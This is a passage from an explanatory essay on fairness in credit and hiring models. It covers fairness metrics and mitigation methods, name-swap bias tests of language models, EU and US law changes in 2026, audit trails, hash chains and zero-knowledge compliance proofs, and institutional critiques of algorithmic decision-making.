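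Others argue that not every metric is a requirement of fairness. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden imagines people in two rooms, each holding a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads. A predictor who relies only on these labels treats nobody unfairly, but the predictor's error rates will generally differ between the rooms if the mixes of coins differ. Of the group metrics, only calibration is sure to hold, so Hedden concludes that the others are not necessary for fairness.

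The example shows that unequal error rates don't prove unfairness, but it is less helpful to a lender, because nobody labels applicants with their true risk. The lender decides what data to collect, and it may make errors in group A because it knows less about the people there. Calibration may be necessary for fairness, but it is far from sufficient, because it doesn't prevent this problem. The lender could give everyone in group A a score of 0.5 and everyone in group B a score of 0.2, and both scores would be perfectly calibrated. With a threshold of 0.3, it would then refuse everyone in group A, including the 500 people who would repay.

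### How a lender meets a limit

A lender whose model breaks the limit can change the training data. If the records contain errors or too few people from one group, correcting them may improve both accuracy and fairness. Another method, called reweighing, keeps the records but counts some more heavily than others. Overall, 35% of the applicants above would default. Reweighing could give defaulters in group A a weight of 0.7 and good payers 1.3, and give defaulters in group B 1.75 and good payers 0.81. Both groups then appear to default at a rate of 35%. But the model learns from default rates that neither group actually has, so it tends to overestimate risk in group B and underestimate it in group A, where more borrowers end up with debts they can't repay.

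The lender can instead change what the learning algorithm tries to achieve. Ordinary training minimizes prediction errors. The lender can add a penalty for unfairness, so that the algorithm minimizes

average error + λ · |f(A) − f(B)|,

where f(A) and f(B) are the shares of good payers wrongly refused. The number λ sets how much accuracy the lender will give up for a smaller gap. The improvement may disappear with new applicants. In Amsterdam's trial of a welfare model, which a later section covers, bias returned in a different form after the city had corrected for it.

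Changing the thresholds is the quickest method because it leaves the model unchanged. To satisfy the four-fifths rule, the lender would have to approve 64% of group A, or 140 more people. If they defaulted as often as the other group A applicants it refuses, 112 of them would default, and the lender would lose $70,000 at the amounts per loan assumed earlier. Separate thresholds may also conflict with equal-treatment law.

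The remaining method uses the fact that many models can be about equally accurate. The lender trains a large number of them, discards those that predict noticeably worse, and chooses the one with the smallest gap from the rest. The same model and threshold then apply to every applicant, and the lender gives up little accuracy. The search takes computing time and staff. The best of several hundred models may also have a small gap partly by luck, so the lender has to measure the gap again on fresh records. No search can get around Chouldechova's identity, so if the base rates differ a lot, even the best model may break the limit.

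### Measuring bias in language models

Companies often use language models for tasks where they have no record of the right answers, so they can't calculate error rates. Researchers instead give the model the same application under different names and compare its answers, a method borrowed from studies of human employers.

In a 2024 experiment with mortgage applications, Bowen and colleagues found that a language model treated black applicants worse than white applicants with identical finances. To be approved equally often, black applicants needed credit scores about 120 points higher. Telling the model to make unbiased decisions eliminated the difference in approvals, which suggested a simple remedy.

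Larger studies of job applications followed in 2025. An and colleagues, in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, had five models score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned identities. The models scored women higher and black men lower than comparable candidates. If an employer had hired everyone above a certain score, these differences would have changed a candidate's chances by about one to three percentage points.

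In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested language models on hiring decisions under more realistic conditions. When they added details such as a company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, instructions against bias stopped working reliably. Interview rates differed by up to 12%, favouring black over white candidates and women over men. The models also inferred race from clues such as the college a candidate had attended, and their written reasoning did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks then located and neutralized the patterns of internal activity that represented race and gender, which reduced the differences to below 2.5% in every case.

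The two job studies found opposite effects for black men, so an employer can't assume that a bias will go in the expected direction. It has to test its own combination of model, instructions and documents, and repeat the test when any of them changes. Newer models have replaced the ones in these studies. The name-swapping method compares files that differ only in the name, so it can't detect a model that relies too heavily on something rarer in one group, such as an unbroken career.

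The studies treat any difference between groups as a fault, which is reasonable for loans and jobs but not for every question. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025), Wang and colleagues point out that the US military draft applies to men and not to women, so a model that gives both the same answer about the draft is wrong. They wrote 16,000 questions in eight scenarios to test whether models distinguish between groups when, and only when, they should. The questions cover both facts, such as the law on the draft, and values, such as whether calling Muslims terrorists does more harm than saying the same of girls. Tests of ten models showed that this ability is separate from what other bias tests measure, and that existing methods of reducing bias can make it worse. A fairness requirement for a language model therefore has to specify which decisions group membership must not affect.

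### European law: permission to measure

Article 10 of the AI Act, under which providers of high-risk systems will have to look for and correct bias in their data, names no metric. To compare groups by ethnic origin, religion or health, a provider also needs sensitive data that the GDPR generally forbids it to process. (Sex and age are not among these special categories, so a lender can compare men and women more easily.)

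The amending regulation of July 2026 moved the permission to use such data from Article 10 into a new Article 4a and widened it. It previously covered only providers of high-risk systems. It now extends to deployers and to providers of other systems and models, so a lender that bought its credit model can test it on its own applicants. But European Parliament and Council attached six conditions:

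- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough.
- The organisation limits the reuse of the data and protects them with up-to-date security.
- It controls and documents access to them.
- No other party receives or accesses them.
- It deletes them once it has corrected the bias or their retention period has ended.
- It records why it needed them.

Some of these safeguards make measurement harder. Read strictly, the ban on access by others would prevent an outside auditor from working with the individual records. If the lender deletes the data after correcting a bias, it has to collect them again to find out whether the bias has returned. The permission also doesn't help if applicants decline to state their ethnic origin. The wider permission expressly doesn't oblige deployers and providers of other systems to look for bias.

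The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor reviewed the proposal in January 2026. They wanted organisations to process sensitive data only where strictly necessary, within a clearly defined scope and with robust safeguards, according to the National Law Review's *EDPB-EDPS Issue Joint Opinion on Simplifying AI Rule Implementation* (2026). The final text requires strict necessity, but its scope is less clearly defined, since it covers any AI system with possible biases likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to unlawful discrimination. The two authorities also worried that postponing the high-risk duties would affect fundamental rights. Lenders may now collect the data for a bias test, but Article 10 won't require the test until December 2027.

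### US law: the retreat from disparate impact

Since Congress amended the law in 1991, a disparate-impact case against an employer has had three steps. The worker must show that a particular practice, such as a test or a model, causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. Even if the employer succeeds, the worker can win by showing that it refused to adopt an equally effective practice with less disparate impact. This last step gives companies, in principle, a reason to look for less discriminatory models.

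In its opinion of 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel argues that disparate-impact liability, as the EEOC has interpreted it, is unconstitutional because it pushes employers to make decisions by race. It reasons that nearly every qualification affects some group more than another, so a cautious employer will adjust its numbers to avoid a lawsuit. The opinion cites *Ricci v. DeStefano*, in which the Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that New Haven acted unlawfully when it discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better on it. The opinion would allow liability only where a disparity suggests intentional discrimination, and employers would only have to show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose.

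This is a serious objection to setting separate thresholds for each group, and to any limit that a company can meet by counting approvals. It is weaker against choosing among equally accurate models, because the chosen model applies the same rule to everyone. Under the opinion, this distinction would probably fail, since even a neutral change counts as discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. A worker can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative existed, but an employer who adopts such an alternative to avoid losing might be accused of discrimination.

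The opinion does not bind the courts, and Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) notes that employers can still be liable. But the opinion is part of a wider policy. Executive Order 14281 calls for an end to disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. The Federal Trade Commission abandoned disparate-impact cases in August 2026, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. By October, the EEOC had asked the White House to review its plan to rescind the Uniform Guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

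The EEOC has also proposed dropping a 60-year-old rule that requires tens of thousands of private employers to report the demographic make-up of their workforce each year, according to ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026). Europe has meanwhile made it easier to use such data to detect bias.

For lenders, the main change is to Regulation B, the credit rule that also governs refusal notices. For decades it recognized an "effects test", another name for disparate impact. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the test and added that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act "does not provide that the 'effects test' applies", as quoted in Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026). The new version, which took effect on 21 July, also narrows the ban on discouraging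 people from applying and restricts special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. A lender no longer breaks Regulation B merely because its neutral model wrongly refuses 20% of good payers in one group and 5% in another.

Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance, another advocacy group and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI, sued in Washington on 27 May. They argue that the Act allows disparate-impact claims, so the Bureau can't abolish them. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that they didn't ask the court to suspend the rule, and written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027. It predicts that the case will reach the Supreme Court, and says the Court may well side with the Bureau because the Act lacks the wording that usually supports such claims.

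The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups filed the other suit on 29 October. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), their side's announcement, says lenders refuse mortgages to applicants of color more often even after accounting for credit score, income and loan size. This is stronger evidence than a raw gap in refusals, but it doesn't establish how many of those applicants would have repaid.

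Lenders still have legal reasons to measure fairness. The law firm Ogletree points out that data can help prove intentional discrimination, which remains illegal. Home loans are also covered by the Fair Housing Act, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the Act allows disparate-impact claims. The Court may soon consider disparate impact again, since Law360's *Employment Authority* reported in October 2026 that a case on it was heading to the Court.

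Some states have their own rules. New Jersey recently adopted one on disparate impact, and the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike it down. In *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, Romero (2026) reports that the lenders say the rule forces them towards race-conscious choices, an objection the Justice Department also makes. New York City requires audits of automated hiring tools, which a later section examines.

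Colorado went furthest with its AI Act of 2024, which would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and to assess the systems' impact every year. On 14 May 2026, weeks before those duties were due to apply, the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

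The new law drops both duties. Companies must instead disclose their use of automated tools, explain unfavourable outcomes, let people correct their data and provide meaningful human review, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. If the lender's model materially influences its decisions, a good payer in group A who is refused a loan will be able to learn why and ask a person to review the decision. But the law won't require the lender to find out that it wrongly refuses good payers in group A four times as often as those in group B.

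## The view that a system's making and use must be recorded

A lender that tests its model for fairness in January may be using a different threshold by March. An applicant it refuses in March can't rely on the January result unless someone can establish what changed in between. Some people therefore treat records of how the lender built and used its system as the first requirement.

### Kroll's case for traceability

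The computer scientist Joshua Kroll argues in *Outlining Traceability* (2021) that traceability is how organisations can put accountability into practice, and that a log of a system's operations isn't enough. To understand why the system behaves as it does, an investigator also needs records of how people created it and for what purpose. A lender's log might contain an applicant's score and the time of her refusal, but the investigator would also need to know why the lender chose this model and who accepted its error rates. Kroll derived a set of software requirements from AI principles and policy documents around the world, and found gaps between those requirements and the tools available to meet them.

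This argument builds on an earlier one about opaque systems. Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, denies that any system is wholly inscrutable, because somebody chose it for a purpose and judged it good enough. Outsiders can examine that judgment even if they can't follow the computation. They can ask who set the requirements, which alternatives the designers considered and why they rejected them, and how they know the finished system does what they wanted. If the organisation has no answers, Kroll blames its management and design, not the technique, and he calls the use of inadequate technology malpractice.

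One of Kroll's examples is a credit model that learns to judge borrowers by their clothes. Good clothes may go with a higher income, but wearing them doesn't make anyone creditworthy, so a critical review should reject the model before it is used to refuse anyone credit. Kroll doubts that an individual right to explanation would achieve as much, because it doesn't address effects on whole groups and leaves the balance of power between lender and applicant unchanged.

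Kroll is persuasive about choices that people made, but less so about the individual case. A lender could document perfectly that it picked the most accurate of five models and still not know why that model refused a particular applicant. Kroll replies, much as Górski does about judges, that human institutions also manage with selective justifications. Rudin would answer that the lender could have picked a model it understood. Their views are still fairly compatible, because a lender that had to record the alternatives it rejected would have to defend passing over a score card.

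Records are also useful when people disagree about values. Kroll (2020), in *Accountability in Computer Systems*, points out that people who can't agree on a definition of fairness may still agree on a procedure for reviewing disputed cases. A fairness limit requires them to agree on the definition first. But the review procedure works only if the records are accurate and unaltered, and if the reviewer and everyone who relies on the reviewer can see that they are.

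### An older practice in engineering

Engineers traced requirements long before machine learning became common. They link each requirement forward to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and backward to its source, such as a law or a customer's request. The forward links show which requirements nobody has implemented or tested, and the backward links show which parts of the system nobody needs. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) cites a definition of traceability as the degree to which each element of a software product "establishes its reason for existing".

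The first Ariane 5 rocket had a software routine that could not have passed this test. Kroll recounts that the routine crashed 37 seconds after launch in 1996 because a number was too large for its format. The guidance system then steered by bad data, and the rocket veered off course and destroyed itself. The routine was meant to balance the rocket on the ground and had no use after liftoff, but the engineers had left it running in case of a short delay. The inquiry found that nobody had fully analysed that decision. A link from the routine back to its purpose might have led someone to ask why it was running in flight.

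According to *ReqToCode* (2026), makers of cars, aircraft and medical devices have to keep such links. They usually do so by hand in spreadsheets or separate management tools, which stop matching the system as people rename and delete requirements. Tools that generate code make this worse by producing more code than people document. *ReqToCode* proposes placing the links in the code, so that developers who use an outdated requirement first get a warning and later can't build the program.

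Links between requirements and code are not enough to trace a machine learning system. The same training program produces a different model when the data change, and sometimes when only a random starting value changes. The record therefore has to include the data, the settings of each training run, the version of the model it produced, and the decisions people made with that version.

### Following one refusal back

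Suppose the lender refuses an applicant in March, and a regulator asks how this happened. With complete records, the investigator could follow this trail.

| Link | What the investigator finds | If the link is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Decision record | Refused on 14 March with a score of 0.34 | Nobody can match her letter to a run of the model |
| Input | Income €21,000, debts €9,000 | A typing error looks the same as a fault in the model |
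| Model version | Version 7, in use since February | A rerun on today's model proves nothing about March |
| Threshold | 0.3, lowered from 0.4 on 2 March | The model gets the blame for a change of policy |
| Training data snapshot | Loans granted from 2019 to 2023; "default" means 90 days late | Nobody can check the data for errors or gaps |
| Test report | January: gap of 4 points between groups, at a threshold of 0.4 | The lender can't show that it tested version 7 |
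| Requirement | Gap of at most 5 points | The 4 points neither pass nor fail |
| Approving person | Head of consumer lending, who signed the January report | Nobody has to answer for the choice |

Each record has to include the identifier of the next. Otherwise the investigator has to guess which of the lender's test reports belongs to which model.

In this case the records show that the applicant would have got the loan in February, when the threshold was still 0.4. A counterfactual explanation would have missed this. The model didn't change, but somebody made the threshold stricter, and nobody repeated the fairness test. The lender required a new test every year and after retraining, but not after a change of threshold. It can correct this for all applicants by adding threshold changes to the requirement.

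Suppose the system logged the new threshold but not who chose it or why. The inquiry then stops at 2 March. The investigator can establish that the lender never tested the stricter policy, but can't tell whether a committee weighed its effects on both groups or an analyst changed a setting because bad debts had risen. Somebody has to write down the reason for a change, because software can't record it automatically as it does the new threshold.

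### Datasheets, hashes and logs

Some of the tools are forms that people fill in. In 2018 Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets, in which the creators of a dataset describe why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and processed it, and who maintains it. A datasheet for the lender's records should include a warning that they cover only people who received loans. In 2019 Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents that describe a model's intended uses, limits and test results, with the results preferably reported separately for each group. Both forms take little work to produce and are easy to read, but they depend on the honesty and diligence of whoever fills them in.

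Engineers use a cryptographic hash to prove that a file is the one described. A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file's contents. Changing a single digit in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash. The lender can store the hashes of its training data, program and settings with each model version. This gives it a lineage, a checkable record of what went into the model. An investigator can then recalculate the hash of the 2019–2023 loan file and compare it with the stored one. A match proves that the file is unchanged, but not that its contents were accurate. If the lender has deleted the file, nobody can recover it from the hash.

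Hashes can also protect a log. For each new record rᵢ, the program calculates

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ + rᵢ),

where H is the hash function, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash and the plus sign means writing one after the other. Anyone who alters record 500 changes its hash and every later one. The lender could still recalculate the whole chain after an alteration, so it has to deposit the latest hash regularly with an outsider, such as the regulator. The log is then tamper-evident, which means that an outsider can detect a later change. But no one will notice an entry that the lender never made or that was false from the start.

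A lender's own log doesn't cover data that come from elsewhere. *Decision Provenance* (Singh, Cobbe and Norval, 2019) therefore proposes recording the whole chain of data behind a decision, and the decision's effects, across every organisation involved. W3C PROV, a common vocabulary for such records, distinguishes things (a credit report), activities (a scoring run) and agents (a person or company). Records written in it show which activity used or produced which thing, and on whose behalf. If a missed phone bill raised the applicant's score, the chain could lead from the lender through the credit agency to the phone company that reported it.

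The lender could also use this information before it decides, for example by rejecting data that are out of date or come from an unknown source. But Singh and colleagues observe that people usually lose track of data that pass from one organisation to another. To prevent this, companies would have to keep compatible records and be willing to share them. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), a study of the social network's software, notes that earlier research had set out what should be traceable but had not mapped where traceability fails in a very large recommender system in daily use.

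### Proving a check without showing the model

A lender may refuse to let outsiders examine its model because the model is a trade secret and the test files contain personal data. A zero-knowledge proof can partly solve this problem by letting one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) built a framework for using such proofs in audits and applied it to a model of financial risk.

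The lender first publishes a commitment, a string that works like a hash and ties it to one model without disclosing the model. Software then rewrites the fairness test as a circuit, a long series of additions and multiplications. Some steps in a neural network, such as replacing every negative number with zero, don't fit this form, so the software checks them against a table of permitted inputs and outputs. Finally, the lender produces a proof that it knows a secret w for which

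C(x, w) = y.

Here C is the circuit and x is the public input, such as the commitment and the five-point limit. The secret w contains the model and the applicants' files, and y is the public result, "within the limit". The regulator can check the proof without seeing w.

The proof guarantees that the arithmetic is correct, but not that the lender supplied the data honestly. Kroll points out that even if a computerised lottery's program is correct, the organiser can run it a million times in private and announce the draw with the preferred winner. A lender could likewise try many samples of applicants and prove the result for the most favourable one. The regulator should therefore choose the sample, and only after the lender has committed to a model.

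The lender must also use the committed model for its real decisions. Scaramuzza and colleagues recall the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, in which software made cars behave differently during emissions tests than on the road. A separate proof for each decision would rule this out but would take a lot of computation. They recommend full proofs mainly for audits on demand and describe methods that need less computation for continuous use. In one, the company ties all its results to a hash chain and proves only a random sample of them.

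If the lender used a different model for 20 of 2,000 decisions and the auditor checked 300 at random, the auditor would have only about a 4% chance of missing all 20. If the lender cheated in just one case, the auditor would miss it 85% of the time. Sampling is therefore good at catching a lender that cheats repeatedly, but it gives a single applicant little assurance about her own refusal.

### What the law asks lenders to record

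Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), the logs are meant to help detect risks and significant modifications, and to let the provider monitor the system after its release and the deployer monitor its operation. The article itself lists what the logs must contain only for remote biometric identification.

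Providers must also keep a technical file for ten years. It must describe the main design choices and the reasons for them, the training data, and the tests, and include test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. But providers and deployers need to keep logs for only six months. That minimum is too short for a lender that needs a year to find out who defaults. Banks must keep the logs with their other records under financial services law, which may mean keeping them longer. For credit systems, these duties start in December 2027.

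A draft European standard, prEN 18229-1, is meant to make Article 12 specific enough to test. The May 2026 draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), defines an event as any change in a state or in a set of circumstances. An expected change that fails to happen also counts, for instance when a loan officer never opens a case that needed human review. The draft groups the events to log by the purpose they serve. The table gives examples of what these classes might mean for a lender.

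| Class of events | Possible example |
|---|---|
| Hazardous situations that could make the system one "presenting a risk" in the legal sense | Refusals in one district double within a week |
| Other situations that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights | The model scores a file with no income in it |
| Possible substantial modifications | The lender starts using the model for business loans |
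| Monitoring by the provider after release | Defaults exceed the predicted risk |
| Monitoring by the deployer | A loan officer overrides a refusal |

Except for remote biometric systems, which have additional rules, the provider decides which events matter and how much traceability is appropriate, based on the hazards it has identified. If a possible harm is irreversible, the provider must keep the logs long enough for someone to identify and attribute the harm. The draft counts interference with fundamental rights as harm, even if the person affected doesn't know about it. A discriminatory refusal of a loan could therefore require the provider to keep logs for years. But the provider may consider the refusal reversible because the lender can still grant the loan, even if the applicant has by then lost the house she wanted to buy.

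Under Article 12, the draft defines traceability more narrowly than Kroll does. The logs must allow an authority or the provider to verify that the system in use was the version placed on the market and that it ran within its intended purpose. A lender could pass this check without recording why it lowered the threshold to 0.3. A second draft standard, ISO/IEC 24970, comes closer to Kroll's idea. According to VDE, the December 2025 version calls for linking log entries to the system's design decisions, data flows and controls. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the international standard supplies the technical foundation and the European one fits it into the AI Act. Neither standard was final in June 2026.

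The US Defense Department adopted traceability earlier, as one of its five ethical principles for AI in February 2020. Under this principle, the relevant staff should understand the technology and be able to audit its methods, data sources and documentation. Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, a toolkit for the department's buyers, prompts them to check whether they and the vendor have budgeted for data and model cards and for a traceability matrix, the table in which engineers link requirements to tests. The toolkit was in use by 2024, but it doesn't show whether the principle still governs the department's purchases in 2026.

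### General-purpose models and agents

A lender that builds on another company's general-purpose model can trace a decision only as far as that company's disclosures allow. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers of such models on 100 indicators, reports that their average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The companies disclosed least about their training data, computing power and what happens after release. A lender will therefore often have nothing to enter in the "training data snapshot" row of its trail.

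The drop overstates how much companies changed their behaviour. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that the index updated its original indicators for the first time in 2025, and it also added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek. Still, Meta, which was already in the index, fell from 60 to 31. IBM came first among the 13 companies, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), and the average remained slightly above its 2023 level.

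If a developer publishes its training data, others can search it. OLMoTrace, released by the Allen Institute for AI in 2025, finds passages in the training data that match the output of the institute's OLMo models word for word. If one of these models drafted a refusal letter that cited a repealed rule, the tool might find the old rule among the training texts. A match shows that the wording was in the data, but not that it caused the output. Finding no match proves little, because a model can paraphrase or combine what it learned.

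Language models raise a further problem because they can give different answers to the same question. Kroll wrote in 2018 that any computer system can be made reproducible and that failing to do so is poor engineering. But a lender that rents a model can't control whether it is reproducible, and the supplier may withdraw the version the lender used. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) offers a more practical standard, which requires an organisation to be able to reconstruct why it accepted a result but not to repeat the model's run exactly. If a language model reads an applicant's payslip, the lender would keep the payslip, the instructions, the model's version, the income it extracted, and the check of this figure against the applicant's bank statement.

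For agents, which carry out a series of actions on their own, the record must also show what authority they acted under. *From Traceability to Justifiability* cites a security principle from the US standards agency NIST, under which an organisation should be able to trace an action to the entity on whose behalf it was taken. If an agent lowers the lender's threshold overnight and the log names only the agent, the investigator can't get any further, just as with the missing reason of 2 March. The log also has to record who gave the agent that power and within what limits. The paper adds that even a complete record doesn't settle whether an action was justified, so somebody still has to judge it.

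### Privacy, cost, security and records for show

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) described audit trails as not yet a mature mechanism for AI. Some form of record-keeping is now common. In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems, and 87% said their organisation automatically recorded information about its system. The survey doesn't establish that these records would be enough to reconstruct a decision. The participants came from an online panel, and most had no more than five years' experience.

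A more complete trail contains more information about people. The lender's log would record applicants' incomes and debts, which loan officer overrode which score, and how long the officer took. A manager could use it to rank staff. Only 18% of those surveyed saw such reuse as a concern. Limits on access and retention help, but they also shorten the trail. If a former borrower has her file erased from the training data, the hash of the whole dataset no longer matches. The lender can reduce this problem by hashing each file separately, so that it can still check the others. Traceability is harder to reconcile with the EU rule that organisations delete sensitive data after correcting a bias. The lender can keep the test report, but nobody will be able to recalculate the result.

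Storing a loan file costs little, but staff time is expensive. In the survey, 47% said that their organisation still kept some records by hand, most often for system documentation or general operations. At least 19% had added record-keeping to a system already in use, and by then the people who remember the original choices may have left. A small lender can reasonably ask for lighter duties where little is at stake. It has a weaker case for lighter duties on thresholds and approvals, which change a few times a year and take minutes to explain.

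Detailed records can also help attackers. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) warns that an adversary with access to audit trails might learn how an algorithm works and exploit it. With enough decision records, a fraudster could work out the lowest false income that would get a loan approved. This is a reason to restrict who can read the log, but not to stop keeping it. Applicants then have to trust whoever has access, unless the lender can offer them proofs like those described above.

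The most damaging objection is that staff will produce records to satisfy inspectors. Of the 100 people Chappidi and colleagues surveyed, 23 said that employees had resisted or evaded record-keeping. One described colleagues who made "mass changes to information" to meet their performance targets, then reversed the changes after the audit. A hash chain with copies outside the organisation would expose such changes, but it wouldn't expose minutes that a committee wrote to make itself look careful. But more than half of the participants said that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and most of them thought the changes were good. Some said their colleagues had become more careful.

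Kroll accepts that records do little if nobody reads them or acts on them. A regulator can at least make them harder to fake by testing the trail. It could pick 20 refusals without warning and give the lender two days to trace each one back to a signature. If one trail in ten were broken, the regulator would have an 88% chance of finding at least one broken trail.

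## The view that injustice lies in institutions more than in models

Some critics think the first question is whether an organisation should be using a model for a given purpose at all. An organisation can explain its model, keep it simple, equalize its errors across groups and document every step, and still use it for something the organisation shouldn't be doing. For example, a regulator who traces 20 refusals to the person who approved a lender's model still doesn't know whether the lender should have been scoring those people.

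Their case is strongest where people have no real choice about being scored. A welfare applicant who objects, for example, can only give up the benefit. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) examines systems that governments use to estimate how likely people are to break a rule, mainly in policing, welfare and migration. Officials mostly aim these systems at groups that are already poor or stigmatized, while the most privileged people largely escape them. Officials train the models on administrative records kept for other reasons, in which an honest mistake on a form may count as fraud. They also choose what the systems are used for, and a welfare office that searches its files for fraud could also search them for people who haven't claimed benefits they are entitled to.

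A fairness metric measures none of this. Suppose a city investigates exactly 5% of the honest applicants in every group, demanding their bank statements and visiting their homes. The gap between groups is zero, whether or not the visits were worth making. A loan applicant is somewhat better off than the city's applicants because she can try another lender, though this won't help if every lender buys its scores from the same agency.

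### Five ways to leave the institution out

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, trace the problem to abstraction, the habit in computer science of describing a system by its inputs and outputs and ignoring its surroundings. They argue that fairness is a property of whole institutions, such as courts or employers, so a program considered alone can't be fair. They describe five errors, or "traps", that follow from overlooking this.

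The framing trap is to test only part of the system that produces the outcome. Suppose the lender's model wrongly refuses 20% of good payers in each group. If loan officers reverse a quarter of those refusals in group A and none in group B, 15% of good payers in A and 20% in B are still refused. *Science and Technology Studies*, an online teaching text, points out that combining two fair models can also produce an unfair result. Suppose a fraud check and a credit model each reject 20% of good payers in each group. If they reject the same people in group A but different people in group B, 20% of good payers are rejected in A and 40% in B.

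Programmers like code that they can reuse, which leads to the portability trap. Software that equalizes selection rates may suit a first screening of job applications, where wrongly accepting someone means the employer holds an unnecessary interview. The same software at a lender would leave some people with debts they can't repay.

The formalism trap is the mistake of treating a formula as the full meaning of fairness. An employer who fires a woman because of her sex breaks the law, while one who fires her for theft usually doesn't, although she loses her job either way. A lender can likewise meet its five-point limit and still ignore an applicant who says her file is wrong. People also dispute what fairness means and revise it through elections and court cases, so a programmer who writes one definition into code takes a side in that dispute.

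The ripple effect trap is to overlook how people change their behaviour once they have the system. A loan officer with a score on the screen may stop asking about a customer's new job. A welfare office that scores fraud risk but not hardship may start to care more about fraud. Selbst and colleagues see this danger in criminal sentencing, where risk scores favour keeping dangerous people locked up over other purposes of punishment, such as rehabilitation.

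The solutionism trap is to assume that the best answer involves technology. If people on welfare make mistakes because they have to report every small change in their circumstances, a simpler rule might prevent more errors than a model could detect. A team hired to build a model is unlikely to suggest changing the rule.

A lender can avoid the framing trap fairly easily by measuring final decisions instead of scores, as in the five-point requirement. Selbst and colleagues don't reject mathematics, but they suggest that designers include at least one social element, such as staff behaviour, in their tests. The solutionism trap is harder to avoid because someone has to raise the question before the project has a budget and a team.

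### Repairing one gap in an unjust world

Even when a measured gap reflects a real injustice, closing the gap may be the wrong remedy. Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, explain this with the distinction between ideal and non-ideal theory in political philosophy. Ideal theory describes a just world and treats departures from it as injustices to reduce. Most work on fairness metrics does the same on a small scale. A society without racism would have no need to consider race, but ignoring race today would not necessarily bring that society closer, and it would end programmes that try to repair past discrimination.

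Suppose women default on the lender's loans more often than men. If the lender has recorded some of their payments wrongly, it should correct the records. If it charged them higher interest, it should lower the rate, because approving more women at the old rate would create more bad debts. If employers pay them less, the lender can do little and someone else has to act. Because the gap could be the same in all three cases, Fazelpour and Lipton recommend starting from an actual complaint, finding its cause, and asking who has the power and the duty to change it. A definition of fairness then serves as a hypothesis about what would help, and people can drop it if it doesn't.

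They also point out that most metrics only compare people with each other. A judge who denies everyone parole without considering their cases treats all groups alike but still wrongs each prisoner. This is a good argument against relying on metrics alone, but a lender can still use one to find a gap and then look for the cause.

The cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane goes further in *Algorithmic Injustice* (2021), proposing a relational account of justice. On this view, people become who they are through their relations with others, including unequal relations of power, and are not self-contained bundles of features that a model can read. Birhane argues that designers should begin with the people a system is likely to harm most, and try to understand their situation before predicting their behaviour. For the lender, this would mean talking to refused applicants in group B before choosing a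 metric. Birhane's proposal is a habit of thought more than a method, so it is difficult to turn into something an inspector could check.

The related data justice movement is concerned with who gains and loses power when organisations collect data. *Data Justice in Practice* (Leslie, Katell and colleagues, 2022) quotes Linnet Taylor's definition of data justice as "fairness in the way people are made visible, represented, and treated" through the data they produce. Taylor's account includes autonomy in choosing technology, which suggests that people should sometimes be able to decline it.

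An institution may also endorse all these ideas without acting on them. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, counted at least 84 initiatives that had published ethical principles for AI, and noted that these closely resembled the principles of medical ethics. But doctors owe a duty to their patients, share a long professional tradition, use tested methods to put principles into practice, and can face sanctions for misconduct. Mittelstadt finds no equivalent in AI development. The analyst who builds a loan model works for a company whose main duty is to its shareholders, and nobody is required to put the applicant's interests first.

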